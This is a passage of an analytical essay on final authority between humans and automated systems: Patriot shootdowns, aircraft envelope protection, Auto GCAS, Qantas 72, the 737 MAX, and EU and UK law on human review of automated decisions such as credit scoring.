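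Hawley reports that after the shootdowns the Army added oversight of engagement decisions and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. But as of 2017, he still thought the training was too short, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when crews faced situations they had not practised.

### Directive 3000.09

The US Defense Department issued its general policy on such weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012, nine years after the shootdowns, and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This includes *operator-supervised* weapons, which let a person stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A Patriot in automatic mode fits this description, while one in semi-automatic mode is closer to the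 directive's *semi-autonomous* weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected.

The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not set one level for all weapons or require a person to approve every shot. It also calls for realistic testing, adequate training, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and clear information about the system's status.

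New autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before they enter service. The 2023 version of the policy exempts some operator-supervised weapons from this review, including those that defend staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption reflects the argument from reaction time. It applies less clearly to the battery that shot down the F/A-18, because that battery was protecting an advancing army division rather than a fixed base.

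The requirement for human judgement probably would not have saved the Tornado. If the British account is right, the crew did exercise judgement and fired within their rules. The requirement for realistic testing sounds more useful, but earlier tests had already revealed the weakness of IFF and the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. It would have helped prevent the shootdowns only if somebody had refused to let the system operate that way until the faults were fixed.

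The rules on controls and status information could have made more difference in the F/A-18 shootdown. A display at the command centre showing that the batteries were in automatic mode, with a warning that "ready" meant "fire", might have stopped the tactical director from giving his order. But the directive would have had to lead to that design, and a display could meet a general requirement for clear information without including the warning.

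Hawley's experience suggests that general requirements may have little effect. He writes that systems such as the Patriot had already been subject to a similar rule of "positive human control" for about 20 years, but nobody had clearly defined it. Officials and developers treated the rule as satisfied even when this meant little more than having someone sit at the controls.

Hawley notes a stricter rule that Congress had applied to certain defences against long-range missiles, refusing to fund them if they could open fire without an "affirmative human decision". Applied to the Patriot, such a rule might have saved the F/A-18, because the tactical director apparently never decided to fire. It would not have saved the Tornado, because its attackers did decide to fire, based on a wrong symbol and an unanswered IFF query. The rule would also have made the Patriots slower against real ballistic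 missiles.

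## Aircraft systems that overrule the pilot

Aircraft designers have sometimes given the machine final authority over the person, the reverse of a rule that only a person may decide to fire a weapon. On many airliners, the flight computers carry out only part of a pilot's command that would take the aircraft outside set limits. On some fighters, an automatic system takes the controls for a few seconds to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

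### Hard and soft limits

An aircraft's *flight envelope* is the range of speeds, angles and loads within which it stays controllable and its structure is safe. In a *fly-by-wire* aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the surfaces on the wings and tail, so engineers must decide how the computers respond to a command that would take the aircraft outside the envelope.

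Airbus chose *hard* limits, which the pilot cannot get past by pulling harder. On the A320 in 1988, it extended them to all the critical boundaries of the flight envelope. According to Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023), the computers limit speed, bank, pitch (how far the nose points up or down), the load on the structure and the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

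Boeing's 777 has *soft* limits, which the pilot can override, unlike hard limits, which give the software a veto. As the pilot approaches a threshold, warnings go off and the controls become heavier (Aviation Today, 1999). A pilot who rolls the aircraft too steeply feels the wheel push back but can overcome it with more force.

Suppose an airliner in level flight comes out of cloud with a ridge ahead, and the pilot pulls the control all the way back. With a hard limit, the computers raise the nose until the wings carry 2.5 times the aircraft's weight (2.5 g), then hold that load. Ignoring the time the load takes to build up, the aircraft is about 66 metres above its original path after three seconds. With a soft limit, the control becomes heavy, but the pilot keeps pulling and reaches 3 g, which puts the aircraft about 88 metres above that path in the same time.

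The extra 22 metres might clear the ridge, but gaining them uses up part of the structure's safety margin. Airliners have a margin of 50 per cent above the 2.5 g design load, so the structure should survive about 3.8 g, though a frightened pilot may pull more than 3 g.

The soft limit offers this extra height only at higher speeds. The lift a wing can produce grows with the square of the speed, so at 1.3 times its stalling speed an aircraft can reach only about 1.7 g before it stalls. It needs about 1.6 times its stalling speed to reach 2.5 g. Below that speed, a pilot who pulls past the critical angle of attack loses lift. Hard protection then has no disadvantage, and it lets the pilot pull fully back at once without having to feel for the edge of the stall.

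Airbus states that accidents from loss of control in flight have fallen by 89 per cent on the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. These aircraft are also newer in other ways, so protection may not explain the whole drop. The figure also doesn't show that hard limits are better than limits the pilot can override, because Airbus counts the 777, which has the second kind, among the protected aircraft. SKYbrary's *SE040*, an industry safety recommendation for new designs, accepts either kind. SKYbrary's *SE202* gives one reason to have some limit on bank: in a study of 18 loss-of-control accidents and incidents, 6 involved excessive bank by crews who had lost track of what the aircraft was doing.

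### The pilot's final authority

International aviation rules give the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft. US regulations also make the pilot directly responsible for its operation. Boeing adopted the principle for its designs, and Flight Deck Friend's *Airbus vs Boeing Differences in Design Philosophy* quotes the company's statement that the "pilot is the final authority for the operation of the aeroplane."

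The legal rule does not require soft limits, because it mainly settles who decides when the captain disagrees with a controller, an airline manager or another member of the crew. One could regard a hard limit as another physical constraint, like the limits of the engines and wings, except that a software limit depends on sensors, and a faulty sensor can make it apply when the aircraft is flying normally.

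In *Aviation Automation* (1996), Charles Billings, a former NASA scientist, made the best-known case for keeping the pilot in charge. He argues that pilots must be in command because they are responsible for the safety of the flight. To command effectively they must be involved, which requires knowing what the automation is doing. The automation must therefore be predictable, and pilots must be able to monitor it. He also argues that people, despite their faults, are good at picking out a signal from noise and at reasoning when information is uncertain. Engineers cannot foresee every emergency, so somebody has to deal with those they missed.

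A China Airlines Boeing 747 is a common example in this debate. In February 1985, it rolled over after an engine lost power at 41,000 feet and fell more than 30,000 feet towards the Pacific. The crew recovered with a pull of about 5 g, which broke pieces off the tail, and everyone on board survived. A hard limit of 2.5 g would have slowed that recovery and might have prevented it, but a hard limit on bank might have stopped the aircraft from rolling over.

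Billings's argument from responsibility is persuasive when the pilot can use the authority it gives him, but less so when he is unconscious or so disoriented that he is steering towards the ground without realising it.

### How the F-16 avoids the ground

Hard turns can drain blood from a fighter pilot's brain until the pilot blacks out, and a pilot concentrating on a target may not notice how low the aircraft is. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with NASA and the US Air Force, and the Air Force put it into service in late 2014.

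The system uses satellite and inertial navigation to locate the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it builds a profile of the highest points ahead and constantly recalculates the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery. When that path is about to touch the profile, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

A hypothetical example shows how late the system can intervene. An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses 100 metres of height each second. It loses 100 metres during the one second it takes to roll upright, then roughly another 140 metres as it pulls up along an arc with a radius of about a kilometre. The system can therefore wait until the aircraft is 240 metres above flat ground (2.4 seconds from impact), plus a margin for error.

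An earlier recovery would leave more room for error, but it would interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose. If a pilot diving at a target intended to pull up at 300 metres, a system that took over at 700 metres would spoil the attack without making the pilot safer. The system avoids most conflicts with competent pilots by waiting until almost nobody could still recover by hand.

FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS introduction* ranks three requirements for a ground collision avoidance system (GCAS): first do no harm, then stay out of the pilot's way, and last avoid the ground. The system acts only if it can establish that the danger is real and that a manoeuvre would help. Needless pull-ups could distract or disorient pilots, who might then switch the system off and lose its protection. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (2025) therefore assesses both the protection and the nuisance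 of a NASA version for light aircraft.

The pilot can still override the recovery or add to it. Lockheed Martin describes a student in Arizona who blacked out in a hard turn. The system rolled his aircraft upright and began to pull up, and he then regained consciousness and pulled harder. In the version that Inagaki described in 2003, the system warned the pilot first and did not step in if he pulled up firmly. This resembles management by exception, though the pilot has very little time to object beforehand and cannot do so if unconscious.

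The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system has a good record. Lockheed Martin says it has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* reports that in tests that finished in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. If those tests were representative, the true failure rate was probably below about 1 in 560, the usual 95 per cent bound. The Air Force was still extending and upgrading the system in 2026, according to U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

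Counting a save also requires a judgement about whether the aircraft would have crashed without the system. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that, of three incidents involving the F-22, which has a different version of the system, Lockheed Martin counted only one as a confirmed save, while the Air Force Safety Center counted all three. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, says the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from ground collisions. This is a developer's estimate, but a dozen saves make a large effect plausible.

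Avoiding ground collisions is unusually well suited to automation because the terrain is fixed and mapped, the right response is nearly always to pull up, and the intervention ends within seconds. Collisions between aircraft are harder to prevent because both aircraft move. AFRL developed a system to prevent both and demonstrated it in flight in 2017, but reported that it still lacked a suitable encrypted data link for aircraft to share their positions.

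### Qantas Flight 72

Auto GCAS does nothing when its data are doubtful. In 2008, the flight computers on an Airbus A330 acted on a false reading because a check for bad data did not cover that case.

On 7 October that year, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), the official report, traces the accident to one of the three units that supplied air data to the flight computers. The unit began sending brief false values, or spikes, some of which were values of one quantity labelled as another. The resulting angle-of-attack readings were far too high.

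To guard against false readings, the computers compared the angle of attack from all three units and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two suddenly deviated from the middle value of the three, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds. If the deviation lasted a full second, they stopped using that unit's angle of attack for the rest of the flight. A single short spike therefore did no harm. But the computers returned to the current readings after the 1.2 seconds, so they used the false reading if a second spike occurred at exactly that moment.

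The aircraft then appeared to be close to a stall. High angle-of-attack protection and a related function that counters upward pitching together pushed the nose down. The captain pulled back on his control, which at first seemed to have no effect. People and objects hit the ceiling. The aircraft soon responded and the crew regained height, but less than three minutes later the nose dropped again, less sharply. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and 9 of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew landed at Learmonth in Western Australia.

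A soft limit might have let the captain resist sooner, but it probably would not have prevented most of the injuries, because the first drop threw people out of their seats before he could do much. Airbus redesigned the check to keep the false value out of the calculation, which was a more useful remedy.

The bureau knew of no other dive caused by this flaw in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. The flaw was therefore a weak argument against protection in general, since stalls and other losses of control had killed many people on aircraft without such protection. The rarity also helps explain why nobody had found the flaw in testing. Designers who let software overrule the pilot have to consider combinations of errors that test pilots are unlikely to encounter.

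Pilots could not simply turn the protection off either. According to Flight Deck Friend, Airbus aircraft have a basic mode, *direct law*, in which the controls move the surfaces without the hard limits, but crews cannot select it by hand. The computers change modes when they detect failures. Airbus says the protections remain after any single system failure, but some or all of them may be lost after several. The protections were still active on Flight 72 when they caused the harm.

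### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two 737 MAX accidents also involved a false angle-of-attack reading, this time on an aircraft made by Boeing, which had made the pilot's authority a principle. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

The MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s. At high angles of attack, they generated extra lift that made the nose rise too easily. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by turning the *stabiliser*, the horizontal part of the tail. Pilots also adjust the stabiliser to "trim" the aircraft, so that it holds its attitude without constant pressure on the controls. MCAS was meant to give the aircraft acceptable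 handling rather than to limit the pilot. On each flight, it took its angle-of-attack reading from only one of the two sensors.

The final report on Flight 610 by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) found that the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. A repair shop had set it wrongly. The sequence ran as follows:

1. The crew retracted the flaps while flying by hand. MCAS could now operate, and its sensor showed a dangerously high angle of attack.
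2. MCAS turned the stabiliser towards nose-down, by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds.
3. The captain pressed the electric trim switch on his control wheel. This stopped MCAS at once and moved the stabiliser back.
4. He released the switch. Five seconds later, the sensor reading was still too high, so MCAS started again.
5. It could now add up to another 2.5 degrees, starting from wherever he had left the stabiliser.

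If a pilot reverses only 2 of the 2.5 degrees each time, after five activations the stabiliser is 2.5 degrees out of place, as far as if he had left one activation unopposed. If he then misses an activation, the error doubles. The pilot has to fully reverse every activation, much as the air traffic controller in the earlier example must keep rejecting the same route.

The Lion Air crew countered MCAS more than 20 times. Shortly before the crash, the captain handed control to the first officer, whose trim inputs were too short to offset it. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals. On earlier 737s, pulling back firmly on the control column also stopped automatic nose-down trim, but on the MAX it did not stop MCAS.

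The pilots could have stopped MCAS for good with two switches between their seats that cut power to the electric trim. A different crew had used them the day before, when the same aircraft showed the same fault, and had flown on to Jakarta trimming by hand. But the pilots first had to recognise the problem while one control column shook to warn of a stall and the instruments disagreed about speed and height. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of a false MCAS activation had not included the other alerts that a faulty sensor would set off.

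The Ethiopian crew knew more because Boeing had issued instructions after the first accident. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report (2019), they turned off the electric trim after the second MCAS activation. By then the stabiliser was well out of position and the aircraft was flying very fast, which made the hand-operated trim wheel extremely hard to turn. The first officer reported that the wheel was not working. The electric trim later moved the stabiliser again, so someone had evidently switched it back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and the crew could not recover.

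The US Federal Aviation Administration cleared a redesigned version of MCAS in November 2020. The software now compares both sensors and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It normally activates MCAS only once for each episode of high angle of attack. It also limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser, so a pilot can always overcome the effect by pulling on the column.

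Comparing the sensors makes a false activation less likely, while the other two changes limit the harm if one happens. Preventing repeated activations would have broken the cycle on both flights, even with a faulty sensor. The redesign disables MCAS whenever the sensors disagree, which is acceptable because pilots can fly the MAX without it. An essential function would need a third sensor or some other check instead.

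### Persisting in a conflict

*Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) defines three terms that describe such conflicts over a control. A party has *access* to a control if it can use it, *pre-emptability* if it can also take the control from the other party, and a *control guarantee* if the other party cannot take it back. When both parties have pre-emptability, each can take the control from the other indefinitely, which the paper calls a state of competition. The trim of the Boeing 737 MAX was in roughly this state while its power was on.

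Tessier and Dehais report an experiment in which people competed with a machine without noticing. Each of 13 participants supervised a ground robot searching for targets while the researchers recorded eye movements and heart rate. When the robot found a target, the participant had to take over and steer it for a clear look. At that moment, the researchers triggered a battery failure, and a safety procedure began to drive the robot back to base.

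The screen showed the change in three ways: the battery symbol went from green to orange, the mode indicator blinked from "manual" to "supervised", and the words "Back to base" appeared. According to the eye tracker, nine of the 13 saw none of these. They kept looking at the camera image and trying to identify the target while the robot kept trying to return to base. The researchers call this narrowing of attention *attentional tunneling*.

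More alarms might not have helped, since the participants had already ignored three. In a second experiment with 11 people, the interface replaced the camera picture for four seconds with a message that the battery had failed and the robot was returning. Nine immediately let the robot go. The other two understood the message but thought they had time to finish before the battery ran out.

The remedy left the final decision with the operator, and the two who carried on at least knew what they were deciding. But it also blinds the operator for four seconds, which may be harmless with a slow robot and dangerous in an aircraft close to the ground. The groups were small, and driving a robot remotely differs from flying. Unlike most of the 13 participants, the 737 MAX pilots plainly noticed that something was working against them, but they lacked a clear explanation of it.

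A pilot can misunderstand the machine even after taking full control and giving it back. In *What the heck is it doing?*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais describe a 2011 trial of a drone helicopter. It was flying to its first waypoint when rain began and a safety pilot took over. He happened to fly it across that waypoint, so the software recorded the first leg as complete. When he returned control, the drone headed for the second waypoint. The team expected it to resume the first leg and took its behaviour for a fault. The paper suggests that designers either require the pilot and the software to share such a change of plan or ensure that both are informed of it, though a message to a person may go unread.

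### When should the machine decide?

The accidents are evidence against giving the machine final authority when it lacks good data, but they do not show that the person should always have it. Inagaki doubted that qualitative argument could settle who should have final authority, and used probability to analyse a decision that pilots may have to make in a second or two.

If an alarm indicates an engine failure during take-off, the crew's response should depend on a speed called V1. Below V1, they should reject the take-off and brake. From V1 on, they should continue, because too little runway may remain to stop and the aircraft can climb on its other engine or engines. The crew must have begun to stop by V1, so an alarm just below that speed leaves them almost no time to think, and the alarm may be false.

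In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki summarises his conclusion that the pilot should have authority over this decision when the alarm comes well before V1, and the machine should have it when the alarm comes almost at V1.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is true and *q* the probability that a pilot facing a true alarm begins to stop too late. Let *h* be the share of false alarms that the pilot recognises and ignores. A needless stop at high speed does harm *F*, and a late stop does extra harm *L*. The machine always stops in time, but it cannot recognise a false alarm. It then does less expected harm than the pilot if

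*pqL* > (1 − *p*)*hF*.

The machine should decide if the pilot's late stops would do more harm than the needless stops that only the pilot would avoid. Suppose 80 per cent of alarms are true, the pilot recognises half of the false ones, and a late stop is five times as bad as a needless one. The machine should then decide if the pilot would be late in responding to more than 2.5 per cent of true alarms. With six seconds left, he may well be late less often than that, but with one second left, he will almost certainly be late more often. If only half of the alarms were true, the threshold would rise to 10 per cent.

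This argument is sound under its assumptions, even if machines do not generally make better decisions than pilots. It assumes that someone knows these probabilities and can measure both harms on one scale. The machine must also have the correct V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight and the state of the runway, and carry out the stop without error. A pilot may see something the model does not include, such as a vehicle on the runway ahead.

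The comparison also leaves out a simple alternative, in which crews agree beforehand to continue if an alarm comes in the last second before V1. They would rarely stop too late, and an aircraft that loses an engine so close to V1 will usually still take off safely, though with a smaller margin. This rule removes much of the advantage of automatic stopping while leaving the crew in charge. An agreed rule cannot help an unconscious fighter pilot, so the case for automatic action is much stronger there.

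The value of *p* can also change during a disagreement, because the pilot's resistance is evidence. Suppose a warning of high angle of attack is true 95 per cent of the time, and pilots countermand a true warning in 10 per cent of cases and a false one in 90 per cent. After one countermand, the probability that the warning is true falls to about 68 per cent, and after a second it falls to 19 per cent. This treats the two countermands as independent, which exaggerates the effect, since a confused pilot may make the same mistake twice. Even so, more than 20 countermands should have been treated as some evidence that the warning was false. The original MCAS made no use of them and started again after five seconds each time.

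## The legal right to overrule an automated decision about a person

The pilots of the 737 MAX could feel software working against them, but when a computer rejects a person's application for a loan or a benefit, that person may see only a letter. If anyone could have stopped the decision beforehand, it was an employee the applicant has never met. Two European Union laws address this problem. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Union's main privacy law, gives rights to the person affected. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require companies to build certain systems so that the staff who use them can overrule them.

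### When a computer may decide alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law that lays down safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

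In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Union's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which a company can breach even if nobody complains. The court rejected the reading that people have to object before the right protects them, which the wording could suggest. Under that reading, silence would count as agreement, as it does under management by exception.

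Under the three exceptions, the computer's decision takes effect, and the person can then give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The article sets out these rights for decisions based on a contract or on consent. The CJEU added that a law authorising automated decisions must provide at least the same rights.

A review of this kind can lead to an override, but it comes too late for a veto. Article 22 also does not suspend the decision while the person contests it. If an office wrongly stops a benefit of €800 a month and takes three months to correct the mistake, the claimant goes without €2,400 in the meantime, even if the office later repays it in full.

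### A score that counts as a decision

The CJEU case began when a lender refused a loan to the claimant, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and passes this score to lenders. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong.

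SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose which factors it had used or how much each counted, citing trade secrecy. It also said that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint, so she went to court in Wiesbaden. The court referred the question to the CJEU, which ruled in December 2023.

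If SCHUFA was right, OQ could not get a full explanation from anyone. The lender might owe her one, but it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew, but would not owe her an explanation because it had not decided anything.

The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as the decision. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. When a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is an automated decision under Article 22. The agency then needs one of the three exceptions and must explain the logic of the score to the person. The Wiesbaden judges doubted that German law provided a valid exception, because it regulated how companies use scores but not how agencies produce them.

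After this ruling, a bank employee's formal power to approve a loan does not exempt the score from Article 22 if a low score nearly always leads to a refusal. But the court did not specify how often a lender must follow a score to be drawing strongly on it. Following it in "almost all cases" is clearly enough, while a lender that follows it in 70 per cent of cases cannot tell from the judgment whether it meets the test.

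A person who contests a score deals with the agency, whose staff can correct the score but cannot grant the loan, so she still has to persuade the bank to reconsider her application.

### What staff must be able to do under the AI Act

The AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that evaluate creditworthiness. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the category also includes systems used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services.

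The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and to halt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

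These powers apply at different times. An employee can prevent a refusal by disregarding a low score before the bank answers the applicant, or override a refusal the bank has already sent by reversing it. Article 14 does not generally say whether a system must wait for approval. Its wording could fit both a program that holds each refusal until an employee confirms it and one that sends refusals unless an employee objects, provided that oversight is effective and proportionate to the risk.

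The stop button affects every case at once, and the system must come to a halt "in a safe state". Stopping it helps only if the resulting situation is tolerable. For a factory robot, a safe state may mean standing still. A benefits system that stops may pay nobody, so its designers have to decide whether existing payments continue while the program is off.

The provider builds in these powers, but the organisation using the system must choose the people who exercise them. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, Article 26(2) requires the organisation to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* also requires public authorities that use high-risk systems, and companies that use them to assess creditworthiness, to examine the effect on fundamental rights before using them.

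Neither article gives the applicant the power to stop anything or makes the employee's decision final within the organisation. The software cannot reverse the employee's override, but a manager may be able to.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a person in a crowd by their face. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This is management by consent with two approvals, so either person can block action on the match. The act's preamble, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, gives the serious consequences of a wrong match as the reason for the rule. It allows the two people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

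Suppose each reviewer overlooks 10 per cent of false matches and rejects 5 per cent of true ones. If their errors are independent, the two let through only 1 per cent of false matches but block almost 10 per cent of true ones. If both reviewers look at the same blurred picture, their errors will tend to coincide, as the false tracks on neighbouring Patriot radars may have done. A second reviewer who knows a colleague has already confirmed the match may also look less carefully.

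The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes two kinds of double check in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). In a sequential check, the second person reviews the first person's decision. In a parallel check, each person decides without knowing the other's view, which reduces the influence of the first judgement. The word "separately" in Article 14 suggests a parallel check but does not expressly forbid the second reviewer from knowing the first one's answer.

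The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In those fields, a wrong match can lead to someone being detained.

### When the duties begin

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late.

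The duties, including those in Article 14, now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as those for credit scoring or biometric identification. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product.

If a system was on the market or in use before the relevant date, the duties apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefits office that introduces a program in early 2027 could therefore have until August 2030, while a private bank could keep using an unchanged scoring system indefinitely without meeting these duties.

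Article 22 of the GDPR already applies and will remain the main protection for most applicants until then.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, as Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* reports.

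Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. An organisation must tell people about significant automated decisions, let them comment, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the result. Under this system, more automated decisions can take effect without a human looking at them first, and people who say nothing will generally be left with the result. This resembles management by exception, but the person affected has no veto window before the decision takes effect.

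The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude token reviewers. Once a human takes a meaningful part in a decision, it is no longer solely automated, and the person affected cannot demand human intervention under these rules. That is reasonable if the reviewer really considered the case. If the reviewer merely clicked "confirm", the decision still counts as solely automated and the applicant keeps the right to human intervention, though she may find it hard to tell whether the review was meaningful. In *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, the law firm Travers Smith takes the test to be whether the reviewer has discretion to alter the decision and does more than rubber-stamp it.

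It can be hard to judge whether a reviewer's involvement is meaningful, for example when the reviewer has full discretion but only two minutes per file, or plenty of time but a manager who dislikes overrides. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. On 31 March 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, opened a consultation on new guidance.

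The British test and the SCHUFA ruling can lead to different results in the same case. Suppose a bank employee studies each file carefully but almost always refuses applicants with low scores. The bank's decision involves a human meaningfully, so it is probably not solely automated under the British test. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the credit agency's score may still be an automated decision because the bank relies on it heavily.

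### One refusal from start to finish

Suppose a woman in Germany applies online for a loan. A credit agency gives her a low score, and the bank's software prepares a refusal. The table shows who could intervene once the AI Act's duties apply to the bank's system.

| Who | What they can do | When | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | Withhold explicit consent, if the bank relies on it | Before the decision | The bank cannot use consent as its exception |
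| The bank's reviewer | Disregard the score | Before the refusal takes effect | The refusal waits or goes out, depending on the design |
| The applicant | Ask the bank for human intervention and contest a solely automated refusal | After the refusal | The refusal stands |
| The applicant | Ask the agency to explain or correct the score | After the score exists, usually after the refusal | Other lenders may receive the same score |
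| The bank's overseer | Reverse the refusal or stop the system | After the refusal, or at any time for the stop | The system continues as before |
| The data protection authority and the courts | Enforce her rights over the data and the score | Perhaps years later | The dispute ends there |

The bank's reviewer is the only person who can block this refusal before it takes effect. The applicant can withhold consent, but the bank may be able to rely on the contract exception instead. Her other rights let her ask somebody else to change a decision that has already taken effect, and that person may look at the file and refuse her again.

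If the woman were claiming a benefit, the authority would probably rely on a law that permits automated decisions. Her rights to human intervention would be similar, but she would be in a stronger position. A bank can usually turn down a customer for commercial reasons, but an authority cannot lawfully refuse a benefit to somebody who meets all the conditions for it.

### Do officials use the power?

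These rules protect people only if reviewers recognise bad decisions and change them. In a 2025 study that the EDPS summarises, Gaudeul and colleagues from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether reviewers do this in hiring and lending. They ran field experiments with 1,400 professionals, as well as interviews and workshops. Some professionals received recommendations from an AI system and others did not. Only one of the two systems used was designed to reduce bias.

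The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. If human oversight filtered out discrimination, they should have rejected the unfair ones more often. They also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests.

The professionals may have been unable to see the bias. Suppose a system rejects 30 of 100 qualified women and 20 of 100 qualified men. The totals show the difference, but each of the 30 rejections may look plausible by itself, and no single file shows whether that woman was one of the ten who would have got the job if they were men. A reviewer who sees one application at a time would need the statistics as well as the power to overrule.

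Older evidence also points to weak oversight, though some of it is hard to interpret. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish program that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed the program's recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. According to the EDPS, this rate may reflect justified trust, but it also raises doubts about whether the officers were judging for themselves.

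The agreement rate alone does not show how well people review a program's decisions. If the program is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, a perfect reviewer changes the other 50 and agrees with it 95 per cent of the time. A careless reviewer who changes 50 decisions at random has the same agreement rate, but typically corrects only two or three errors and reverses 47 or 48 correct decisions. An auditor has to know which decisions the reviewers changed and whether they were right to change them.

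Experiments in medicine come closer to measuring this because the researchers know the right answers. In a 2023 study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Wrong suggestions significantly lowered their accuracy, whatever their experience. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, incorrect recommendations lowered accuracy when they came with limited but easily understood explanations. A lawmaker might reasonably demand expertise and a clear explanation, but in these studies they did not reliably protect people from a wrong recommendation.

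Staff in public offices may also have good reason not to use their formal power to override a decision. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override the classification, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

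Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and demanded money back when the two did not match. Employees were supposed to check the debt notices, but their performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many passed them on without a proper review.

Judges have more independence than a job-centre adviser, but they also need to understand the scores they receive. Judges in the Basque Country can use a tool, first developed for the police, that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. According to research cited by the EDPS, judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret the tool's results and sometimes followed them uncritically.

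These cases show that people can formally hold a power to override for years while having little time, information or encouragement to use it. They come from a paper about the weaknesses of oversight, so they are not evidence of how often reviewers fail in general.

### Can a right to human review do harm?

Ben Green argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) that these policies can legitimise bad systems. If people often can't catch an algorithm's mistakes, requiring them to do so gives little protection. The requirement may still reassure the public and make it easier for an agency to introduce a system that people would not have accepted without a human in charge.

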